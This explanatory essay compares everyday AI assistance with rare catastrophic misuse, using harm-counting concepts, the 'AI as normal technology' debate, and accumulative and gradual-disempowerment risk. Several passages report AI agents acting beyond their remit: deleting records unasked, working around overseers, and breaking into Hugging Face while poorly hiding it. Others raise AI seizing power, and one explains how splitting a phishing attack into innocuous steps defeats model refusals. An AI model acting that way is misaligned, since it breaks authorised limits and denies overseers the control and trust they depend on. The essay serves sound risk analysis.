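# Does everyday AI assistance matter more than dramatic AI misuse?

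## What is being compared and how harm is counted

People use general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models, for letters, homework, spreadsheets, software, medical questions and companionship. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from over 30 countries and international organisations, puts the number of weekly users at 700 million or more early in the year. More than a billion people now use AI. The same systems can also answer questions about pathogens and about breaking into computer networks, and a few users might want to do something terrible with the answers.

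Companies, governments and researchers have limited money and attention for guarding against AI's harms. They disagree about how much should go to everyday uses and how much to possible disasters. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using the same words but counting different things.

### Two kinds of help

**Mundane assistance** is help from AI that makes tasks people could already do somewhat faster, cheaper or better. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot's draft to write to a supplier in ten minutes instead of thirty has had mundane assistance. So has a swindler who uses the same chatbot to fix the spelling in a fake invoice. The help still counts as mundane even though the invoice is a crime, because the swindler could have sent it anyway.

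**Dramatic misuse** is the use of AI with intent to harm, in a way that contributes to a single event with very large harm. The standard example is a small group that uses a model's help to grow a dangerous pathogen and then releases it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a short, direct path from a model with the relevant capability, to the pathogen's release, to mass injury and death.

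Definitions of "very large" harm vary. Chin defines a catastrophe as an event that causes roughly several million deaths or more, or severely disrupts the world's social and political order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The exact figure matters little as long as it stays the same throughout an argument.

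Whether a use of AI counts as everyday assistance or dramatic misuse depends on its outcome, which often can't be determined from a single request. Translating a customs form is a routine task, but if the shipment contains equipment for a nerve-gas attack, the translation contributed to dramatic misuse, even though a developer who saw only the form had no way to know.

This comparison leaves out harm from AI agents that act against their users' wishes, because mundane assistance and dramatic misuse both involve a person who gets the help they asked for. An agent carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, and it may delete records nobody told it to delete or work around the people meant to oversee it. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that arise from the way AI changes behaviour and institutions), and they put loss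 of control under malfunctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise separates misuse, where humans use AI for harm, from misalignment, where the AI system pursues the wrong goal.

There is also a technical reason to leave loss of control out of the comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of a misuse scenario without language models, then estimates how much the models add. A loss-of-control scenario has no such baseline because it can't happen without AI. Leaving this category out doesn't mean it is small, and it can overlap with misuse, since a criminal's AI agent may go further than the criminal intended.

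### What AI adds

**Uplift** is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the best tools available without it. To measure it, researchers typically give one group internet search and another group search plus an AI model, then set both the same task. Suppose 200 of 1,000 novices finish a laboratory procedure with search alone, and 250 of 1,000 finish it with search and AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing the AI group's success rate by the search group's, which gives an uplift of 1.25. This ratio is simple, but it can mislead because it doesn't show how many more people succeeded. If AI raised successes from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the uplift would be 5, but AI would have produced 4 extra successes, compared with 50 in the first example.

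*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how organisations use the word "uplift". Researchers at the think tank RAND use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. A comparison of everyday assistance and misuse needs RAND's broad sense, because only that one covers both.

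**Marginal risk** is the harm AI adds beyond what would have happened without it. If swindlers took $10 million a year from a town's residents before AI and $11 million after, and nothing else changed, the marginal harm is $1 million, even if every swindler now uses a chatbot. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for counting harm this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much models with downloadable weights add to misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow.

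The increase has to be in absolute terms. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The comparison also depends on what "without it" means. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can make a risk look negligible. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% in a world with no AI, and five successive models each raise it by 0.1 percentage points. Each model looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they have raised the chance from 1% to 1.5%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.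 *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the same problem in the safety policies of AI developers, who do not consistently specify which baseline they use. A company deciding on one release may have reason to compare it with what is already available, but assessing AI's overall effect on the world requires the baseline without AI.

### The two sums

**Expected loss** is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Safety engineers have long described risk through those two quantities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces the idea to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and to an international safety standard that combines the probability of harm with its severity. *CENTRY* (2026) turns the pair into one number and defines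 AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends expected harm as the basic measure for misuse, with the harm that AI adds kept apart from the harm that would occur anyway. For a rare event, then:

> expected loss = probability × severity

A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, although the event would cause no deaths in nearly every year and a million in the rare year it happened. AI's share is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it. AI can increase that share by making the event more likely, more deadly, or both.

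Ordinary use calls for a different sum:

> diffuse effect = users × uses per user × effect per use − whatever people and institutions offset

The effect per use can be a benefit or a harm. The last term covers everything that reduces that effect, such as a bank blocking a fraudulent transfer, a teacher moving an exam back into the classroom, or an office worker using half of the saved time to check the chatbot's arithmetic.

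Small or rare effects add up to large totals when a product has a billion users. If each user saves one minute a day, together they save about 17 million hours a day, roughly the daily labour of two million people working eight-hour shifts. If the same product seriously harms one user in 100,000, it harms 10,000 people, although most users would never meet any of them and a company could call the product 99.999% safe.

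A large multiplier also magnifies mistakes. If the true saving is thirty seconds rather than a minute, the estimate is more than eight million hours a day too high. Rare harms are even harder to estimate, because researchers may never see them. An experiment would need about 300,000 participants to have a 95% chance of including even one person who suffers a 1-in-100,000 harm, and many more to show that the AI caused it.

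The number of users also affects the two kinds of harm differently. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as bad health advice, probably increase with the number of people exposed. The risk from biological weapons depends on the few people who want one, and releasing another model may add little risk if those people already have an equally helpful model. Williams and colleagues doubt that the added risk is so small in practice, since an attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may get more help from two models than from one.

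### Putting both in the same units

Comparing the sums requires a common unit, and much of the judgment involved in converting them is easy to miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that AI causes very different kinds of harm: economic losses, physical injury, diffuse damage such as the erosion of trust, and violations of rights such as privacy. These harms may have no common measure.

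Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a five-step scale with equivalents for each kind of harm. The top step lists both a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. Taken literally, that values a life at $100,000, and the researchers caution that the anchors may not be equivalent. A loss of $100 each for a billion users also comes to $100 billion, so a harm that most of its victims would barely notice can rank as high as an epidemic that kills a million people. Some readers will see this as a flaw in the scale, and others as a fair way to count small losses across many people.

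Even when harm is counted only in deaths, regulators do not always treat the same expected number of deaths as equally bad. Koessler and colleagues report that many industries have one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country.

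The result also depends on how far down the chain of causes the count goes and how long a period it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit could cover only the direct effects of AI, which would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors but leave out workers who lose their jobs to it. That may be a sensible rule for a company's release decision, but it would bias a comparison between ordinary use and dramatic misuse, because it excludes a large possible harm from ordinary use and almost nothing from misuse. The period matters because an event with a 1% chance each year has almost a 10% chance of happening within ten years. A bioweapon may also take several years to develop, so a count that stops after twelve months can miss it.

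### Three senses of "matters more"

Someone who believes that everyday assistance matters more than dramatic misuse may mean any of several things, and the answers need not agree.

The claim that everyday AI assistance matters more than dramatic misuse may be about harm so far or expected harm. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI risks already have documented harms, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. Counting past harm gives more weight to whatever happens often, but expected harm can be large even for something that has never happened.

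The comparison may be about harm alone or about harm weighed against benefit. In setting limits, Koessler and colleagues count only harm as risk and consider benefits when they ask how much risk is acceptable. The choice matters a great deal here because everyday assistance has many benefits and dramatic misuse has none.

The comparison may also be about total harm or about how much harm one more unit of prevention would avert. Another safety researcher may do more good working on a smaller harm that is easy to reduce than on a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. This marginal value of safety work is what matters when a team divides its effort.

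In an example with invented figures, an official believes that AI-assisted fraud and other everyday harms cost $20 billion a year, while everyday use brings $200 billion a year in benefits. No dramatic misuse has yet occurred, but the official believes there is a 1% chance each year of one that would cost $5 trillion. The official expects another $10 million of prevention to cut either the everyday harm by 0.1% or the chance of catastrophe by 0.02% of its present size.

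| Question | Everyday use | Dramatic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm last year | $20 billion | none |
| Harm expected next year | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected harm set against benefit | $180 billion gain | $50 billion loss |
| Loss averted by another $10 million of prevention | $20 million | $10 million |

This official can say without contradiction that everyday use has done more harm so far, that dramatic misuse is the greater danger next year, that AI is well worth having, and that the next $10 million should go to fighting fraud. The last answer is the easiest to overturn. If the money could cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.05% of its present level instead of 0.02%, it would avert $25 million in expected harm from catastrophe and should be spent on that instead.

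Three positions on the real figures have serious defenders. The first is that most of AI's effect, good and bad, comes through ordinary use, because nearly all the activity is there and because people and institutions adopt new technology at their own pace. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) helps set out the second, that ordinary use can itself lead to severe harm, as small effects persist and reinforce one another without any single event that would raise the alarm. The third is that rare, severe misuse should come first, because harm is heavy-tailed, with a few very large events making up much of the total, so even a small probability of catastrophe can outweigh many everyday losses.

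## The view that AI's effects come mostly from ordinary use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people and institutions stayed in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the idea of AI as something like a new species, autonomous and possibly superintelligent. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. They also leave out military AI because so much of it is classified, which is a sizeable omission for comparing AI's worst harms with its everyday ones.

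### From a capability to an effect

The argument rests on dividing technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is when one person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. A better model's effect on a hospital therefore depends on whether somebody builds a useful product with it, whether the hospital buys the product, and whether doctors and nurses change how they work.

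Each stage can be slow. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, developed a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting cases that doctors had already caught. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why high-stakes fields adopt new methods so cautiously. They and their colleagues reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods.

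Real-world learning is slow for a related reason. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better driving allows more time on the road and so produces better data, but this took more than two decades because crashes are so harmful. Exam results can hide this difference. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, which mostly tests knowledge of the law, but much of a lawyer's work requires judgement that can't be marked against an answer key.

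Firms also keep much of their knowledge in employees' heads, where no model can learn from it, and employees need time to change their habits. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar timescale for AI. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor added a few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that a system therefore can't remove them by improving its own design.

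*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses human abilities. A hospital needs meetings, money and technicians to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can get a second opinion on a treatment plan by opening a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People had to rebuild workplaces around older technologies before those could spread. A language model needs little integration because it takes instructions in ordinary words, much as a junior colleague would, and a more capable one might even help clear away the remaining red tape.

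The doctors are good evidence that people don't wait for their institutions before they use AI, but weaker evidence that medicine has changed, because a doctor who asked one question last year counts the same as one who asks ten a day. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about generative AI in general, noting that 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024 but that it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure, since a government aide could get a tariff policy out of a single session. Even if the group is right that AI is spreading quickly, a doctor checking a treatment plan is receiving everyday assistance, and faster spread of that kind would make ordinary use matter more, and sooner. It would also leave societies less time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor's whole position relies on societies having that time.

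The AI Futures Project's second point is harder to answer with history. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, along with governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know their own tools better than anyone, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not delay AI that speeds up AI research. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepted a limit of this kind, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, perhaps through AI that improves itself. He argued that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

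### Why everyday harms would come first

Narayanan and Kapoor list many systemic risks of AI, including entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, the erosion of trust and mass surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks are far more important than the catastrophic ones. They argue that AI does good and harm mainly when it is deployed, and that because people and organisations deploy it to pursue their own interests, it amplifies the conflicts and weaknesses a society already has. During the Industrial Revolution, workers crowded into cities and endured harsh conditions and exploitation, although no machine had malfunctioned and nobody had plotted to cause this harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's systemic harms to be very serious but probably not existential, unlike writers who think small harms can accumulate into a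 catastrophe.

Harms of this sort also tend to escape correction. When a self-driving car injures someone, the public knows whose car it was. Regulators revoked the licence of the self-driving company Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, so the companies that run them have felt much less pressure from customers or regulators. Some harms from AI will be as easy to trace as a car accident, but governments need to give deliberate attention to those that resemble the harms of feeds, since the companies responsible may never have to pay for the damage.

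Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the expected-loss calculation that would put rare disasters first, because it needs a probability. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from accident records, and poker players can calculate them from the rules of the game, but for an AI catastrophe there is no record of similar events and no exact model. Forecasters' figures are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an online reply to their essay, objects that a low probability doesn't justify a low priority, because priority should depend on probability times impact, and the impact could be enormous.

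The official in the earlier invented example ranked catastrophe above everyday harm, at $50 billion a year against $20 billion, because the official believed catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year. At 0.1%, the expected loss from catastrophe would be $5 billion, and everyday harm would rank first. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates that vary tenfold can't settle the order, but their own ranking of the harms also depends on the catastrophe being unlikely.

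Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, also focus on everyday change, but for different reasons. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they compare large language models with markets and bureaucracies, which systematically reorganise relations among people. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for advice seems to be dealing only with a machine but is drawing on the many people who wrote the text it learned from. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, had already argued that such models let people use information others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi regard AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution. They think nobody can predict its consequences, though researchers can study them as they happen.

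In his blog post *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell describes the dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* as mostly about speed and superintelligence. The social-technology view is instead about which relationships AI changes, and adding up the effects on individuals can miss those changes. If every job applicant uses a chatbot to write a cover letter, each saves an hour, but employers lose one way of telling applicants apart, which a total of the hours saved would not show.

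### Misuse and the case for downstream defence

Even if ordinary use accounts for most of AI's effects, a few people could still use AI for something terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor take this danger seriously but doubt that AI models are the right place to stop it. Their example is a phishing attack on an employee of a large company. The attacker searches social media for personal details, picks a target, writes a persuasive email and uses the stolen password. Each step could be ordinary work on its own. Only the attacker's own code combines them into an attack, so a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud.

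Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses anything a fraudster might ask for will also refuse marketers' legitimate requests, and a more permissive one will help both. Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's personal information, to help it judge intent. That would break the basic security rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, and it would create a new store of private data to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in training models to refuse, because it has reduced offensive and biased output and hinders casual wrongdoers, but they deny that it can be the main defence.

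They would put the main defences downstream of the model, where attackers have to reach their victims or obtain materials. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and security training for staff work against a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Building a biological weapon requires materials and equipment, so suppliers can screen buyers and orders. AI can also strengthen these defences. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed programs unusual inputs to expose flaws that defenders can then fix before attackers find them.

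Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online and the same defences apply. This doesn't follow, because the same defences will let more attackers through if more people try. A screening system that stops 99% of attempts will miss about one in a hundred attempts and ten in a thousand. The order desk may be the best place to stop an attacker, but AI can still raise the number of attackers who get that far, and that increase is AI's marginal risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk because AI needn't act on its own to cause a disaster if it lowers the skill that a human attacker needs.

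The alternative to downstream defence is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning models with downloadable weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could expose them all. They favour resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Bernardi and colleagues had already favoured it in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), where they noted that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on harmful capabilities and access to them, and proposed a three-step cycle through which societies could adapt.

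Some resilience measures, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections, should help however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that others could help or harm, depending on how it develops. Releasing models openly, for example, would spread defensive tools and weaken monopolies if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Many readers accepted the essay's argument about the economy but resisted its argument about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, discussing the essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed that AI's effect on jobs had so far been gradual, but thought the dangers in biology and cybersecurity could justify "extraordinary" government restrictions on what companies release. Criminals don't face the delays that slow a hospital's use of AI, such as procurement, staff retraining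 and regulatory approval.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede the point about delay, explaining that slow diffusion was their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how much resilience a society builds. They oppose most extraordinary restrictions because these act before any harm has occurred and burden companies for what criminals might do. They add that nuclear controls have worked to some degree because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck and rivals can match the most advanced models within months.

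This reply is in tension with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI spreads slowly through institutions, because defenders are mostly organisations. A hospital that takes years to adopt an AI scheduling tool may also take years to adopt AI that finds holes in its network. If institutions are as slow as the two claim, defences will spread slowly too, and attackers will have the advantage in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and they say that well-run tests before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. Those measures may be enough, but they have to make up for the delays that Kapoor and Narayanan otherwise treat as normal.

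By 2026 the worry had a concrete example in Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argued that the model had shifted the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers, and separately considered how long this would last. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was a loss-of-control incident with no human attacker, but a criminal could use the same skills. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they called it plausible that AI agents would upset the balance between offence and defence, and said the evidence justified urgent action.

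They admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They also admitted paying too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide release. That admission weakens the original claim that risk comes mainly from deployment.

They also argued that events had confirmed one of their central expectations, that danger would grow continuously and give warning. The agents' misbehaviour became public when the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is somewhat reassuring about AI agents, but less so about a small group working on a pathogen, who have every reason to keep quiet until they release it.

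### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position when they founded a research organisation with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the first seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. At the opposite extreme are people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more work from people who take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

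The authors use medicine as an example. One camp predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years. The authors agree that trials take years but want to know how to shorten them, so they ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators should change.

This view has changed most since 2025 on AI that automates AI research. In the original essay, the authors said such self-improvement might be possible, but they expected people to hand over the work gradually and argued that the pace of research had little direct bearing on AI's effects. By November 2026 they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they made measuring progress towards self-improvement the first item on their research agenda. They still see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable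 answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced.

Much else stayed the same. The 2025 essay had already called AI potentially transformative and made resilience its main policy. The three authors still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they say that resilience is now the most neglected defence and must become central. Between the two statements, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harms, since chatbots were already affecting users in ways almost nobody had predicted.

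Critics have repeatedly objected to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of human work, which would make the world very abnormal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from anything before it, because AI imitates human thought, which earlier technologies only assisted. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal. Their thesis, which they call a very weak claim, is that a long causal chain runs from a capability to its effect on society. They say "AI as Technology" might have been a better title.

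That answers the complaint about the word, but a claim so weak that almost everyone accepts it can't show that everyday harms outweigh catastrophic ones. To show that, they need the stronger claims that societies will have time to adapt and that defenders will keep up with attackers. Some of their firmer predictions already look less secure. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median public forecaster and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that the models would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. That alone would not refute the prediction, but a clear lead afterward would.

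Resilience depends on governments, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments are ready to provide it. They blame paralysis in the American federal government and observe that politicians can more easily justify restricting a few AI companies than making changes across society. If policymakers don't invest in resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to impose controls on AI that cost more and protect people less.

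## The view that small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's everyday harms to be serious but not to threaten civilisation. Other writers think much the same harms, such as lost jobs, false information and surveillance, could end in disaster. **Accumulative risk** is risk that builds up through many small effects, with no single decisive event. If this risk is large, adding up the money and jobs lost each year will understate the harm of everyday use.

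### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, as would a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord also requires "a single decisive event", which rules out a series of misfortunes that are only catastrophic in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view. A standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources, including people, to make more paperclips.

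Kasirzadeh proposes a second route, in which many lesser disruptions weaken society over years until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares it to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total can alter the climate permanently. She draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. A disturbance can grow as it spreads from part to part, as when one failed power station overloads the next. When slowly rising pressure passes a critical point, the whole system changes abruptly.

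Her example is set in 2040. AI-made fakes and tailored propaganda have polluted public information so badly that people can hardly debate rationally. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance once typical of autocracies, so people censor themselves and trust their governments less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

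Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash and set off riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors used to be minor, begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

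In Kasirzadeh's theory, a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the shock in this scenario is a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. If people launched the attack, it would also count as dramatic misuse. The scenario gives more support to the idea that everyday harms could raise the death toll of an attack than to the idea that small harms could produce a catastrophe by themselves.

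Ord could also reply that the cyberattack was the decisive event, but how much of the loss to attribute to it would still be in dispute. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people in a robust society but a million in a weakened one. The weakened society has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. Preventing the attack would avert all 10,000, and restoring society's strength would avert 9,000. Both figures are correct, but they add up to almost twice the total, so the deaths can't be divided into a share due to everyday AI assistance and a share due to misuse.

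One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But countries recovered from the pandemic, and the same connections helped distribute vaccines. Interconnection makes a global crisis more likely, but not necessarily permanent.

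### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a trigger, a malicious user or a disobedient machine. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. These systems also need people's work and cooperation, which pushes them to provide what people want even when nobody is steering.

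For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because employers need their work and pay them for it. If AI did that work more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and they would have less say over what the economy produced.

Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police officers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live largely on income from sources such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from AI systems might need its citizens even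 less.

Culture has had a similar safeguard against destructive ideologies, because they needed living believers and the communities they ruined tended to lose out to other communities. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going even as it harmed the people who held it.

Each step towards this outcome can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because its rivals already do and decide faster. A student who expects AI to do accountants' work soon trains for something else, which leaves fewer human accountants and makes the switch to AI more necessary. Everyday assistance could start the process. *Who's in Charge* (2026) suggests that people working alone will first lose out to people working with AI assistants, and that what these people and their assistants produce together may drift from what people working without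 AI would have valued.

Much safety research tries to make an AI system do what its designer wants. Suppose it succeeds completely, and a company's AI raises profits, a ministry's AI keeps order and a political party's AI wins votes, all as instructed. Even so, the company no longer needs workers and the ministry no longer needs willing officials. This happens because the people giving the instructions are competing, and anyone who holds back loses out. More obedient AI might even speed this up, since owners would have less reason to keep a person involved as a check.

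Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps on payments from the state, but have little influence over society's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they may be unable to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and electricity.

The obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing the money, would protect people's incomes but weaken their influence over the state, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, but expect these to be stopgaps, because the more a limit reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Chin concludes that much of this risk has to be managed downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. Narayanan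 and Kapoor also want most defences downstream, although they expect a much milder outcome.

### Adding harms and compounding harms

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that, at least at first, no single actor dominates the world and change is slow enough for people to follow.

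The second claim does most of the work, and Bales supports it with four ways in which harms could weaken a society's ability to respond to other harms:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and leave the government less able to act.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealth could shield the people with the most power from AI's harms, so they would have less reason to act.
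- Disinformation could prevent a society from agreeing on what its problems are.

A simple model shows why interaction matters so much:

> this year's harm = new harm + g × last year's harm

Here g is the amount of harm that each dollar of last year's harm causes this year by leaving society less able to cope. Suppose AI causes $10 billion of new harm every year. If g is 0, the yearly harm stays at $10 billion, which adds up to $300 billion over thirty years. If g is 0.5, the yearly harm rises and levels off at $20 billion, and if g is 0.9, it levels off at $100 billion. If g is 1.1, the yearly harm grows without limit and reaches about $1.6 trillion in the thirtieth year.

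The model has a threshold at g = 1 only because the harms feed one another. When each harm has the same effect whatever came before it, there is no breaking point. Bricks piled on a bridge until it breaks also interact. Their weights simply add up, but the last brick does far more damage than the first because of the bricks already there.

A large number of small harms is not enough to show that a catastrophe is coming. The accumulative argument also needs evidence that earlier harms are weakening whatever limits later ones, such as courts, hospitals or public trust.

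Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which could prevent other kinds of harm. Bales sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for someone looking for dangers, but it means the polycrisis model can't show whether AI's harms would, on balance, amplify or restrain one another.

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become permanent. A few people or states could gain lasting control, societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. Bales calls all three speculative.

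### Why gradual harms are easy to overlook

In the model, a society with g = 0.9 suffers $27 billion of harm in the third year, and one with g = 1.1 suffers $33 billion. Researchers could easily mistake one society for the other, even though the first is heading for a costly but stable future and the second for ruin.

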